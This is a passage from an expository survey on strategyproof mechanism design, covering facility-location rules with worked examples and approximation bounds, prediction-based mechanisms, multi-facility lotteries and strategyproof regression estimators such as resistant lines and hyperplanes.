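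No other placement of the phantoms does better. Suppose that a share G of them is at or below ½, and consider two populations. The first has a share 1 − G at 0 and the rest at ½, and the second has a share 1 − G at ½ and the rest at 1. The estimate is close to ½ for populations almost identical to either of these. The means of the two populations are G/2 and (1 + G)/2, so the errors are (1 − G)/2 and G/2. These sum to ½, so one of them is at least ¼.

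This error is entirely due to strategyproofness. Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1950 that without this requirement, the estimator with the lowest worst-case error adds √n values of ½ to the sample and takes the mean. Its error vanishes as the sample grows.

### Evenly spaced phantoms

For n agents on a scale from 0 to 1, this rule puts the phantoms at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Andrew Jennings proposed it in 2010 as the linear median, and Caragiannis and colleagues discovered it independently. In *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021), Aziz, Lam and colleagues trace an indirect version to a 2005 paper by Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy.

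Proportionality determines the positions of the phantoms. When k agents report 1 and the other n − k report 0, a generalized median returns its kth phantom, and a proportional rule must return k/n. Aziz and colleagues proved that, for agents with distance preferences, the rule remains the only proportional one that also respects unanimity. They did not have to assume that it treats agents alike, because this follows from the other conditions.

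Suppose that 51 of 100 residents live at 0 and 49 at 1. The median puts the library at 0 and leaves 49 people with the longest possible walk. Evenly spaced phantoms put it at 0.49, which is also the mean. Aziz and colleagues show that if k of the n agents share a location, the facility is at most 1 − k/n away from them. If the facility is at a point y above these k agents, then at least n of the 2n − 1 reports and phantoms are at or above y. At most n − k of those are reports, so at least k are phantoms. The kth-highest phantom is at (n − k)/n, so y is at most (n − k)/n. The same argument applies if the facility is below the k agents.

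However, the rule has a poor worst-case ratio for squared distances. Suppose nine residents live at 0 and a tenth lives at 0.1. The lowest phantom is also at 0.1, so the facility goes there, and the sum of squares is 0.09. The optimum is 0.009, so the ratio is 10. The median puts the facility at 0 and has a ratio of only 1.11. With n agents, the same example gives a ratio of n. By the bound 1/q, no rule that keeps the facility between the outermost agents can have a higher ratio, since at least one agent is always on the far side.

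The two standards rank the rules differently because the ratio divides by the optimal cost. When the agents almost agree, a small error therefore raises the ratio a lot but adds little to the squared error. A designer who expects agents to be spread out has reason to prefer the evenly spaced phantoms. Jennings and colleagues prove that if every location is equally likely, these phantoms give the lowest expected sum of squared distances of all strategyproof rules. For bell-shaped distributions cut off at 0 and 1, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the phantoms beat the median for most combinations of mean and spread, especially when the spread is large. Aziz and colleagues show that the plain average leads to the same site as the evenly spaced phantoms when agents exaggerate strategically.

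### Rules that use a prediction

The designer may also have a prediction of the best site, for example from past data. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) uses two ratios to judge a rule that relies on such a prediction. *Consistency* is the ratio when the prediction is correct, and *robustness* is the worst ratio however wrong the prediction is.

For the largest distance on a line, a deterministic strategyproof rule can have a consistency of 1 and keep the usual guarantee of 2. The status quo rule achieves this by placing all n − 1 phantoms at the prediction. A correct prediction is the midpoint of the outermost reports, so the facility goes there. A wrong prediction still leaves the facility between the outermost reports, which preserves the guarantee of 2. If the prediction is off by e, the facility is at most e from the midpoint, so a small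 error increases the largest distance only slightly.

A designer can improve the guarantee against bad predictions by tossing a fair coin to choose between this rule and left-right-middle, which gives a consistency of 1.25 and a robustness of 1.75. *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami, 2024) studies randomized rules of this kind.

For squared distances, the designer has to trade consistency against robustness. If all the phantoms are at the prediction, a wrong prediction can put the facility at a single outlying agent, and the ratio can reach n. Suppose instead that the designer puts cn phantoms at the predicted mean, where c is between 0 and 1, and divides the rest equally between the two ends. If the prediction is correct but the facility is not at the mean, at least a share (1 + c)/2 of the agents is at the facility or farther from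 the mean on the same side, so the bound 1/q gives a consistency of 2/(1 + c). If the prediction is wrong, that share is at least (1 − c)/2, and the robustness is 2/(1 − c). With c = ½, the consistency is 4/3 and the robustness is 4, while both are 2 for the median.

Minimizing total distance on a line needs no prediction, because the median is already optimal. In the plane, the best deterministic rule has an approximation ratio of √2, and Agrawal and colleagues improve on this ratio by using predictions, when those predictions are correct. They prove that no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a better trade-off between consistency and robustness than theirs.

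A prediction can lose its value if the designer can ignore a fixed number of agents as outliers when measuring the cost. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) shows that, when the cost is the largest distance on a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule with consistency below 2 has finite robustness. One agent's move can put every agent who isn't ignored at a single point, where the optimal cost is zero. A rule with a finite ratio must then choose that point, even if the prediction is somewhere else.

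### Off the line

Gomes and colleagues found another way to lower the ratio for the largest distance, without randomness. A radio mast that serves a road can stand beside it. Their rule places the mast directly out from the midpoint of the leftmost and rightmost reports, at a right angle to the road and at half the distance between those reports. With residents at 0 and 10, the mast stands beside the point 5, at a distance of 5 from the road. Each resident is about 7.07 from the mast, and the optimum is 5, so the ratio is √2 ≈ 1.41, which is lower than the 3/2 of the best lottery on the road.

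By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the mast to an agent at x is

((l + r)/2 − x)² + ((r − l)/2)² = ½(l − x)² + ½(r − x)².

The right-hand side is the average of the agent's squared distances from the leftmost and rightmost reports. Choosing the leftmost report and choosing the rightmost report are both strategyproof rules, so the agent can't reduce either term by lying. If the resident at 0 reports −2, for example, the mast is closer to them along the road but further from the road, and their distance from the mast rises to about 7.21. Gomes and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule in this setting has a ratio below √2.

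### Fairness before or after the draw

For a randomized rule, the largest distance can be defined in two ways. Most researchers find the largest distance after each possible draw and take its expected value. Barak and Talgam-Cohen propose computing each agent's expected distance first, then taking the largest.

Suppose the rule chooses the leftmost report l or the rightmost report r with probability 1/2 each. An agent at x has an expected distance of ½(x − l) + ½(r − x), which is half the range for every x between l and r. This equals the optimal largest distance, so the ratio before the draw is 1. After the draw, the agent at the other end is a whole range away from the facility, so the ratio is 2.

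Left-right-middle also has a ratio of 1 before the draw. An agent at distance t from the midpoint has an expected distance of a quarter of the range plus t/2, which is half the range for the outermost agents and less for everyone else. Left-right-middle has a ratio of 3/2 after the draw, so it does at least as well as the simpler lottery by both measures. But the simpler lottery is universally strategyproof, so agents cannot gain by lying, whatever their attitude to risk.

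These exact results hold only on a line. In the plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no rule that is strategyproof in expectation has a ratio below about 1.605 after the draw. Gomes and colleagues independently prove a lower bound of 1.577. Before the draw, the best known rule has a ratio of about 1.598, and the best lower bound is about 1.09. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also show that as the number of dimensions grows, the lowest possible ratio by both measures approaches 2, the ratio of a fixed dictator.

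## Two or more facilities on a line, 2009 to 2026

A town that builds two libraries needs a rule for choosing two locations, and each resident walks to the nearer one. As with a single library, the planner usually wants to minimize the total distance residents walk. But building at the two sites that do this gives residents a reason to lie about where they live.

Suppose three residents live at 0, 4 and 9. The best plan gives the resident at 9 their own library and has the other two share one, for a total distance of 4. If the shared library goes to the lower of the two reports, 0, the resident at 4 can report 5. The reports 5 and 9 are then the closest pair, so the libraries go to 0 and 5, and this resident walks 1 instead of 4. If the shared library goes to the higher report instead, the resident at 0 can report −2. The libraries then go to −2 and 9, and this resident walks 2 instead of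 4.

The one-facility theory doesn't apply to two facilities, because an outcome is a pair of points and an agent cares only about the nearer one. A resident at 4 is as happy with libraries at 4 and 5 as with libraries at 4 and 100. The outcomes no longer lie on a line along which an agent's satisfaction falls steadily on either side of a peak.

Option sets are still useful if an agent's option set is defined as all the places where some report by that agent would produce a facility. *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2010) shows that a deterministic strategyproof rule must always put a facility at the point of this set nearest to the agent, as with one facility. So if an agent moves to a place where a facility already stands, the rule must keep a facility there. The set may have gaps, as it may for one facility when agents have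 distance preferences.

The table gives the best guarantees for total distance on a line, where n is the number of agents. The entry n − 2 holds for five or more agents.

| Facilities | Best deterministic ratio | Best known randomized ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | n − 2 | about 3.519 |
| 3 | none, if the rule is anonymous | 6 |
| 4 or more | none, if the rule is anonymous | n |

### Deterministic rules for two facilities

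Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed *Two-Extremes*, which puts one facility at the leftmost report and the other at the rightmost. The two outermost agents each have a facility at their own location, so they cannot gain by misreporting. Any other agent can change the outcome only by reporting a location beyond one of the ends, which moves that facility further away from them. If the other agents report 0 and 10, an agent's option set is everything except the points strictly between 0 and 10.

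With n agents, the total walking distance under Two-Extremes can be n − 2 times the optimum. Suppose one agent lives at 0, 98 live at 1 and one lives at 1000. Two-Extremes builds at 0 and 1000, so 98 agents each walk a distance of 1. The best plan builds at 1 and 1000, so only the agent at 0 walks, also a distance of 1. The ratio can't be higher than n − 2 because in the best plan each facility serves a block of neighboring agents, and Two-Extremes builds at the outermost agent of each block. No agent walks further than the distance to the outermost agent in their block, which is at most what the two of them walk together in the best plan. Each of the n − 2 inner agents therefore adds at most the optimal total.

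For the largest distance the same reasoning gives a ratio of only 2, which is why most research on several facilities concerns the total.

Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better ratio than Two-Extremes. With five or more agents, every deterministic strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio is either Two-Extremes or always places a facility at the report of one fixed agent, the dictator. Two-Extremes is therefore the only such rule that treats agents alike.

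A dictator doesn't improve the ratio. Suppose the resident at 0 in the town of 100 is the dictator, so one library is at 0. If the other library is between 0 and 2, the resident at 1000 walks more than 998. If it is anywhere else, each of the 98 residents at 1 walks at least 1.

In the dictatorial rule that Fotakis and Tzamos describe, the second facility goes on the side where the outermost agent is further from the dictator. Its distance from the dictator is the larger of that agent's distance and twice the distance of the outermost agent on the other side. If the dictator is at 0 and the outermost agents are at −3 and 2, the facility goes to −4. The agent at 2 can move it to their side only by reporting 3 or more, which puts it at 6 or beyond, too far away to help them.

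Lu, Luo and Zhang (2024), in *Design and Characterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Game on a Line*, found three further classes of dictator rules. They also proved that any deterministic strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio puts at least one facility at or beyond an outermost report, unless it puts both at the same point. Such a rule can't have a good ratio even when it is given a correct prediction of the best plan. Suppose one resident lives at 0, 49 live at 1, 49 live at 1000 and one lives at 1001. The best plan builds at 1 and 1000, for a total distance of 2. The rule must instead put a facility at or beyond 0 or 1001, or put both at the same point, and the total is then at least 50. As more residents are added at 1 and 1000, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of residents.

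### Three or more facilities without chance

Fotakis and Tzamos proved that, for three or more facilities on a line, no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a bounded approximation ratio, even when there is only one more agent than facilities.

For three facilities, their proof puts one agent at 0 and one at a large number λ. Two more agents, A and B, are 1 apart and more than 3λ² further to the right, with B to the right of A. If the agents at 0 and λ shared a facility, the cost would be at least λ, while the optimum is 1, so a rule with a ratio below λ must give each of them a facility and use only one for A and B. Suppose that facility is at B's location. (If it is at A's, the argument is a mirror image, and if it is between them, B can move to it.) The proof then reaches a contradiction in four steps.

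1. The facility stays with the right-hand member when the pair moves left, as long as the two remain close together and far from everyone else.
2. A has no facility at their own location, so their option set has a gap there. Let l be its left end. The gap can't reach back near λ, because A could then stand inside it, more than λ² from any facility, in a case where the optimum is only λ.
3. Move A to l + ε, just inside the gap. The rule must now put a facility at l, the nearest point in A's option set. Then move B to l. A facility already stands there, so one remains.
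4. The pair is now at l and l + ε. The rule has a facility at l, and it must also have one at l + ε, because the facility stays with the right-hand member. The agents at 0 and λ have to share the third, which costs at least λ, while the optimum is ε.

A and B have swapped places by the end of the proof, so it works only for anonymous rules, which ignore agents' names. Fotakis and Tzamos left open whether the result also holds for rules that treat agents differently. They also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule, anonymous or not, has a bounded ratio for two facilities on a road network with three long branches.

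### The Proportional mechanism

In 2010 Lu and colleagues showed that a lottery avoids the linear loss for two facilities. Their *Proportional* mechanism puts the first facility at the report of an agent drawn uniformly at random, as random dictatorship does, and the second at another report drawn with probability proportional to its distance from the first. If the reports are 0, 1, 4 and 7 and the first facility is at 0, the second goes to 1, 4 or 7 with probability 1/12, 4/12 or 7/12. The ratio is 4 on a line and for any other distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

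To see why lying doesn't pay, fix the first facility at a distance d from some agent. Let W be the sum of the other agents' distances from that facility. Let A be the same sum with each term multiplied by the distance our agent would have to travel if the rule drew that report. A truthful agent has an expected distance of A/(W + d), since they travel nothing if the rule draws their own report. If they report a point e away from their true location, their weight becomes some w of at most d + e, and their expected distance is

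(A + w·min{d, e}) / (W + w).

The lie helps only if A(w − d) is greater than w·min{d, e}·(W + d). The agent never travels more than d, so A is at most Wd. Since w − d is at most both w and e, d(w − d) is at most w·min{d, e}. Together, these bounds show that the lie can't help. Exaggerating makes the rule draw the agent more often, but the rule then builds the facility in the wrong place.

### Mixing two lotteries for two facilities

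The ratio of 4 stood for 16 years, until *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, August 2026) improved on it by mixing Proportional with a new rule, *Global Pair*. Global Pair draws a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them. It also has a ratio of 4 on its own, but the two rules do badly in different towns. The table shows the expected total distance in two towns where the optimum is 1.

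| Rule | 1 resident at 0, 98 at 1, 1 at 1000 | 1 resident at 0, 100 at 1, 100 at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Extremes | 98 | 100 |
| Proportional | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| Global Pair | 2.97 | 3.88 |
| Proportional with probability 2/3, otherwise Global Pair | 3.50 | 3.26 |

Ma and Peng capture the difference in a single number. Let cᵢ be agent i's distance in the best plan and δ the distance between its two facilities. The *dispersion* is

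h = Σ cᵢ·min{cᵢ/δ, 1} / Σ cᵢ,

which lies between 0 and 1. It is about 0.001 in the first town, where the optimal facilities are 999 apart, and 1 in the second, where they are 1 apart. Global Pair has a ratio of at most 3 + h and Proportional of at most 4 − h/2. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, h cancels out and the ratio is at most 11/3, or about 3.667.

Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, independently found the same mixture and analyzed it more closely for the line, where the bound for Proportional improves to about 4 − 0.928h. Choosing Proportional with probability about 0.519 then gives a ratio of (74 + 4√3)/23 ≈ 3.519, and no other fixed mixture of these two rules does better.

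Global Pair is strategyproof in Euclidean space of any dimension, including the line. Ma and Peng's proof uses Ptolemy's inequality, by which, for any four points, the product of the two diagonals is at most the sum of the products of opposite sides. The inequality fails on some road networks, and on one of them Ma and Peng found an example with 14 agents in which one can gain by lying. Proportional is strategyproof even where the inequality fails.

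Ma and Peng also raised the lower bound for randomized strategyproof rules. Lu, Wang and Zhou (2009), in *Tighter Bounds for Facility Games*, had shown that no such rule has a ratio below 1.045, and Ma and Peng raised this to (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207. Their proof places m agents at 0, m at 1 and a smaller group of k at ½. The best plan builds at 0 and 1, leaving the middle agents ½ from a facility. If one middle agent instead reports the remote point −m, the best plan for the reports builds at −m and ½. Under a rule close to optimal in both cases, that agent would benefit from lying, because the lie would bring a facility to their true location. A strategyproof rule must therefore serve the middle group too well in the first case or too badly in the second, and the resulting bound is greatest when k is about 0.59m.

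### Why the Proportional mechanism does not extend to three

The obvious extension to three facilities places the third at a report drawn with probability proportional to its distance from the nearer of the first two facilities. Lu and colleagues found that agents can manipulate this rule.

Suppose so many agents live at 0 that the first facility almost certainly goes there. Another thousand live at 1, ten live at 1,000,000 and one lives at 1,000,100. The second facility almost always goes to one of the eleven distant agents. If it goes to the group of ten, the thousand agents at 1 have a total weight of 1,000 in the third draw and the lone agent has a weight of 100, so there is about a 9 percent chance that no facility goes to 1. If the second facility goes to the lone agent, the group of ten also has a total weight of 1,000, and the chance that no facility goes to 1 is one half.

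An agent at 1 would therefore like the second facility to go to the group of ten, and can make this more likely by claiming to live there while the other 999 still report 1. The lie reduces the chance of having no facility at 1 from about 12.8 to 12.7 percent. Each draw treats the earlier ones as fixed, so an agent can gain by influencing which competing location the rule removes first.

The lie would fail if the designer could force agents to use the facility at their own report, because the liar would sometimes have to travel a million units. Fotakis and Tzamos showed that this requirement makes the sequential rule strategyproof, with a ratio of at most 4k for k facilities.

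Without such a condition, the best guarantees before 2026 grew with the number of agents. The most general came from *Equal Cost*, a later rule by Fotakis and Tzamos. It covers all reported locations with k separate intervals of equal length, as short as possible, and then tosses a coin. On heads, it places facilities at the right end of the first interval, the left end of the second, and so on, alternating. On tails, it uses the opposite ends. Every agent then has the same expected distance, half the length of an interval. An agent who shortens the intervals by lying ends up outside them, and the extra distance outweighs the gain. With any placement of k facilities, some agent must travel at least half the length of an interval, so the rule's expected total distance for all n agents is at most n times the optimum.

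### Drawing the facilities together

Two papers in August 2026 showed that three facilities allow a ratio that doesn't depend on the number of agents. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) introduced the *Random-Anchor Volume* mechanism, which opens a facility at the report of a random agent, the *anchor*. It then draws the other two reports as a pair, weighting each pair by the product of the two gaps between the three locations.

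With reports of 0, 1, 4 and 7 and the anchor at 0, the lottery looks like this.

| Pair | Gaps | Weight | Probability | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1/7 | 3 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 and 6 | 6 | 2/7 | 3 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 and 3 | 12 | 4/7 | 1 |

The rule favors well-spread locations, which here means leaving out the agent at 1, who is close to the anchor. Averaged over the four possible anchors, the expected total distance is about 1.64, compared with an optimum of 1. According to the paper, OpenAI's AI system GPT-5.6 Sol discovered this mechanism and proved the paper's results.

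Jia's *Product-Gap* mechanism uses no anchor. It draws all k reports at once, weighting each set of k by the product of the gaps between neighboring reports in the set. For the same four reports, the weights are 3 for {0, 1, 4}, 6 for {0, 1, 7}, 12 for {0, 4, 7} and 9 for {1, 4, 7}, and the expected total distance is 1.6. With two facilities there is only one gap, so the mechanism is the same as Global Pair.

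Random-Anchor Volume has a ratio of at most 4(k − 1) when agents are truthful, which is 8 for three facilities. The ratio of Product-Gap is exactly 2k, which is 6 for three facilities and 4 for two. Both proofs start from the fact that among any k + 1 agents, two neighbors must share a facility in the optimal plan, so the gap between them is at most the combined distance they travel in that plan. A product of gaps can therefore be large only if the optimal total is large or if the gaps separate groups that the optimal plan also separates. With three facilities, Product-Gap comes close to its ratio of 6 when one agent is at 0 and 100 agents are at each of 1, 2 and 3. The optimal total is then 1, and Product-Gap's expected total is 5.71.

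### Why truthfulness holds for three facilities and fails for four

Aziz and colleagues first reduce the problem to a fixed anchor. The rule draws the anchor without regard to where anyone claims to live, so it is enough to show that lying doesn't pay for any given anchor. If the agent is the anchor, the truth puts a facility at their door. Otherwise, put the anchor at 0 and the agent at t, and consider a false report r. The comparison uses four quantities:

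- Z is the total weight of the pairs that do not include the agent.
- A is the same total with each weight multiplied by the agent's distance to the nearest facility.
- U(r) is the total weight of the pairs that include the agent when they report r.
- B(r) is that total with each weight multiplied by the agent's distance to the nearest facility.

A truthful agent has an expected distance of A/(Z + U(t)), and a liar has (A + B(r))/(Z + U(r)). Lying therefore pays exactly when

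A·(U(r) − U(t)) > B(r)·(Z + U(t)).

The left side is the gain from being drawn more often, and the right side is the loss from having the facility at r instead of t.

In the example, the agent at 1 has Z = 12, A = 12 and U = 9, so their expected distance is 12/21, or about 0.571. If they report 1.1, U rises to 9.68 and the rule ignores them slightly less often. But the facility it builds at their report is then 0.1 away from them, and their expected distance rises to about 0.598.

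To prove that the liar's gain never exceeds the liar's loss, Aziz and colleagues multiply out both sides of the inequality and group the terms by the other agents involved. Most terms involve three other agents. Any one of the three can be drawn with the liar, while the other two form a pair drawn without the liar. One of these arrangements can favor lying, but the three together never do.

The main tool is an inequality for the weights that resembles Ptolemy's. Any four reports can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two weights. None of these products exceeds the sum of the other two. With the anchor at 0 and reports of 1, 2, 4 and 7, for example, the products are 12, 24 and 30. The inequality proves the result for lies that are large compared with the distances to the three other agents. For smaller lies, Aziz and colleagues treat the sum as a function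 of the size of the lie and show that it never drops below zero.

The argument fails with four facilities because agents who live at the same place can help each other. Suppose 101 agents, including the liar, live at 1, and one lives at 2. Another hundred groups live just below 0, with the 2ʲ agents of group j at −1/(100·2ʲ). The anchor is again at 0, so an agent at 1 travels distance 1 whenever the rule draws nobody from 1.

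If everyone is truthful, a set that includes two agents at 1 has a gap of zero and is never drawn. If one of these agents reports 1.001 instead, every set that combines that report with one of the other hundred has a small gap and gains a little weight. These sets put a facility exactly at 1, where the liar is, and they make it less likely that the rule draws nobody from 1. The lie hurts the agent only when the rule draws their report and none of the other hundred, and then only by 0.001.

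With three facilities, the anchor, the liar and one neighbor fill all three places. In this example the liar's gain is 0.251 and the loss is 0.409. With four facilities, the agent at 2 or anyone below 0 can fill the remaining place, so there are more of these free sets. The gain is then 0.22497 and the loss 0.22453, so lying benefits the agent. Adding enough agents at 0 makes the anchor almost certain to be there, so the lie also helps when the anchor is random. For five or more facilities, each very distant agent added effectively reserves one facility, which leaves the four-facility problem.

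Jia proved that Product-Gap is also strategyproof for two and three facilities and manipulable for four or more, using an almost identical example. In that example, lying reduces the agent's expected distance from 0.00724556 to 0.00724554. A planner might well ignore so small a gain, but it violates strategyproofness, and the gain could be larger in other examples.

### After August 2026

*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (October 2026) studies a version of the problem in which the planner can build only at certain sites and each agent approves of one or both facilities. On a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 7 for the total distance. The best universally strategyproof rule, a lottery over deterministic strategyproof rules, has a ratio between 2.5 and 3.

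The August results still appear to be the best for the standard problem. The lowest possible ratio for two facilities on a line is between 1.207 and 3.519. For four or more facilities, nobody has found a strategyproof rule whose ratio is independent of the number of agents, except in special cases such as when there is one more agent than facilities. Aziz and colleagues suggest keeping the anchor and replacing the product of the gaps with some other function of the locations.

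## Lines and hyperplanes through chosen reports: a 2004 claim and its 2018 repair

Least absolute deviations extends the median to regression by minimizing the total absolute error. Statisticians have also fitted lines by taking medians of slopes or of *residuals*, which are labels minus predictions. *Strategy-proof estimators for simple regression* (Perote and Perote-Peña, 2004) defined a family of such rules for a single feature and claimed that they are strategyproof. Chen and colleagues found that the claim is false for some of these rules. In 2018 they proved it for the rest and extended those rules to any number of features.

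In one of Perote and Perote-Peña's examples, a firm's head office knows how many workers each division has but relies on division managers to report how many clients they served. The head office fits a line to the reports and uses it to allocate resources. Perote and Perote-Peña note that the head office must commit to the rule in advance, because it may want to switch to another one after the honest reports have come in.

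### The clockwise repeated median

The analyst first picks two sets of agents, S and S′, using only the public features, which must all be different. The rule then has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each member of S to each other member of S′, and measure how far the arrow would have to turn clockwise to point straight up. This angle is 90° for an arrow that points left and 270° for one that points right.
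2. Find the median angle for each member of S.
3. Find the median of these medians, and draw the line along the arrow that has this angle.

If S and S′ both contain every agent, the rule is an adaptation of Andrew Siegel's 1982 repeated median. If S contains the agents with the lower features and S′ contains the rest, it is a method that George Brown and Alexander Mood published in 1951. Perote and Perote-Peña claimed that the rule is strategyproof whenever S is contained in S′ or the two sets are disjoint.

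Chen and colleagues disproved both parts of the claim with examples. In the first, S consists of the points (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and S′ consists of (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). The agent at 4 has the label 3 but can report 1.8.

| Member of S | Median angle if all are truthful | Arrow points to | Median angle after the lie | Arrow points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 315° | (4, 3) | 301° | (4, 1.8) |
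| (3, 1) | 90° | (0, 1) | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (5, 1.9) | 88.1° | (2, 2) | 95.7° | (4, 1.8) |

If everyone is truthful, the median of the three angles is 90°, and the line through (3, 1) and (0, 1) is y = 1, which predicts 1 for the agent at 4. After the lie, the median is 95.7°, and the line through (5, 1.9) and (4, 1.8) is y = 0.1x + 1.4. It predicts 1.8 for the agent at 4, which is closer to the true label of 3.

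The agent can do slightly better by reporting just under 1.9. The prediction at 4 is 1.72 for any report up to 1.72, equals the report between 1.72 and 1.9, and drops to 1 when the report passes 1.9. On each side of this jump the prediction is either constant or equal to the report, but it is not continuous, so the rule fails the condition for strategyproofness.

The jump is possible because the features of the two sets alternate. When the agent at 4 lowers their report, the angle of an arrow from the left falls, but the angle of an arrow from the right rises. The lie therefore raises the angle at (5, 1.9) above the one at (3, 1), and the rule switches to a different line.

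The example also contradicts a property that Perote and Perote-Peña attribute to their rules, that points below the fitted line always have larger angles than the chosen arrow and points above it smaller ones. After the lie, (3, 1) is below the line but has a smaller angle. This affects the definition of the rule, because Perote and Perote-Peña compute the intercept as the median of y − bx over the members of S, where b is the slope, and assume that the resulting line passes through the two chosen points. In this example it does not. The formula gives y = 0.1x + 0.7, which predicts 1.1 for the agent at 4. That is still better for the agent than 1, so the agent gains from lying whether the rule uses this line or the one through the two chosen points.

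In the second example, S has five members, and S′ has the same five and five more. If an agent with feature 12 and label 11 reports 0, the line through the two chosen points predicts about 9.8 for them instead of 9.5, which is closer to their label. This gain depends on drawing the line through the two points. With the intercept formula, the same lie would move the prediction from 10 to 9.8, farther from their label.

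A first version of the correction appeared in 2017, when Chen, Podimata and Shah, in *Strategyproof Linear Regression*, reported "a serious bug" in the 2004 proof. They recovered strategyproofness for some choices of the two sets and conjectured that coalitions can't gain either. The 2018 paper proved this. A clockwise repeated median is group strategyproof if it meets one of three conditions:

- S and S′ are the same set.
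- A vertical line separates S from S′, so that every feature in one set is lower than every feature in the other.
- S and S′ have no members in common, and one of them has only one member.

The last condition makes one agent a partial dictator, since the line always passes through that agent's report. Statisticians call rules that meet the second condition resistant lines, and Chen and colleagues showed that the other two conditions also lead to resistant lines.

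### Resistant lines

To fit a *resistant line*, the analyst splits the agents into a left group and a right group by their features and chooses the line whose median residual is zero in each group. Brown and Mood put half the agents in each group. John Tukey's version uses the outer thirds and ignores the middle third, so the agents there have no influence on the line and no reason to lie.

Suppose the left group has the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the right group has (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 9). The analyst can find the slope by taking the median slope from each left point to the right points, then the median of those three medians. The slopes from (0, 0) are 1.25, 0.8 and 1.5, with a median of 1.25. The median slopes from (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 1 and 2. The median of 1.25, 1 and 2 is 1.25, and the line is y = 1.25x. The residuals are 0, 0.75 and −1.5 on the left and 0, −2.25 and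 1.5 on the right, so the median is zero in both groups.

The agent at 5 has the label 4 but gets a prediction of 6.25. Reporting 0 doesn't help, because their residual is already negative and lowering it further doesn't change the median. If they report 7 instead, the line becomes y = 1.4x and their prediction rises to 7, which is further from 4. Whatever this agent reports, the prediction stays between 6.25 and 7.5, so no report brings it closer to 4 than the truth does.

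Least squares gives almost the same line for these points, y = 1.25x − 0.25, and predicts 6 for the agent at 5. But if that agent reports 0, the prediction falls to about 4.8.

Chen and colleagues extend the rule beyond medians. Their *generalized resistant lines* set the kth smallest residual on the left and the k′th smallest on the right to zero, for any k and k′ fixed in advance. All of these rules are group strategyproof.

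| Residual that is zero on the left | Residual that is zero on the right | Line for the six points |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Median | y = 1.25x |
| Smallest | Smallest | y = x − 1 |
| Largest | Largest | y = 1.4x + 0.6 |
| Smallest | Largest | y = 2x − 3 |
| Largest | Smallest | y = 0.5x + 1.5 |

The clockwise repeated median produces the last two lines when S and S′ both contain all six agents. Its final step takes the median of six angles, and the lower middle angle gives y = 2x − 3 while the upper one gives y = 0.5x + 1.5. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any even number of agents, the fitted line separates the left half of the points from the right half, though points from either half may lie on the line. Siegel's original estimator takes medians of slopes instead of angles, and for these points it gives a slope between 1 and 1.25. The adapted version is strategyproof, but it chooses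 one of the most extreme lines available.

### More than one feature

With two features, the formula describes a plane with three coefficients, so the natural extension is to form three groups and look for a plane that makes the median residual zero in each. In general, the formula has d coefficients and describes a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a plane in any number of dimensions, and there is one group for each coefficient.

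This construction resembles the *ham sandwich theorem*, which Arthur Stone and John Tukey proved in general form in 1942. In three dimensions, one flat cut can halve two slices of bread and a piece of ham, wherever the three pieces lie. In d dimensions, one flat cut can halve any d objects. John Elton and Theodore Hill proved a version for finite sets of points in 2011. An agent's d − 1 features and label form a point in d dimensions, so a cut that halves d groups of agents is a regression formula with a median residual of zero in each group, unless the cut is vertical.

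The theorem alone is not enough, because it allows several cuts and covers only cuts into halves. An example with one feature shows both problems. One group is the single point (0, 0), and the other has the points (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −3). The lines y = 0, y = x and y = −x all pass through the first group's point and make the median residual of the second group zero. No line through (0, 0) makes the second group's smallest residual zero.

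William Steiger and Jihui Zhao solved these problems in 2010 for groups that are *well separated*, meaning that a flat cut can separate any of the groups from the rest. If the points also meet a mild condition on their positions, then whatever number of points is chosen for each group, exactly one cut touches every group and has the chosen number of each group's points on or below it. *Computational Complexity of the α-Ham-Sandwich Problem* (2020) points out that this result, called the generalized ham sandwich theorem, doesn't include the original theorem, which needs neither assumption.

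Steiger and Zhao's result cannot be used directly here because they separate the points in the space that includes the labels. If the grouping depended on the labels, agents could change it by lying. Chen and colleagues therefore require the groups to be well separated by their public features alone. With two features, this means that no straight line passes through all three groups' areas, where a group's area is the smallest convex shape that contains its members. Three groups near the corners of a triangle meet this condition, but three groups in a row do not, because a line can run through all of them.

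A *generalized resistant hyperplane* is the hyperplane for which the kth smallest residual is zero in each of d groups separated in this way. Each group's k is fixed in advance and may differ from the others. With one feature, the hyperplane is a generalized resistant line.

### Why coalitions can't gain

The proof depends on what Chen and colleagues call the hyperplane comparison lemma: for any two different formulas, there is at least one group whose members all get a higher prediction from the first formula than from the second, or all get a lower one.

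With one feature, two different lines cross at most once. The two groups' ranges don't overlap, so any crossing point is outside at least one of them, and one line is above the other throughout that group. With two features, two different planes agree only along a straight line on the map, if at all. That line misses the area of at least one group, so one plane is above the other throughout that group. The same reasoning works for any number of features.

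Suppose a coalition changes the formula by lying. By the lemma, the predictions of some group all rise or all fall. Say they all rise.

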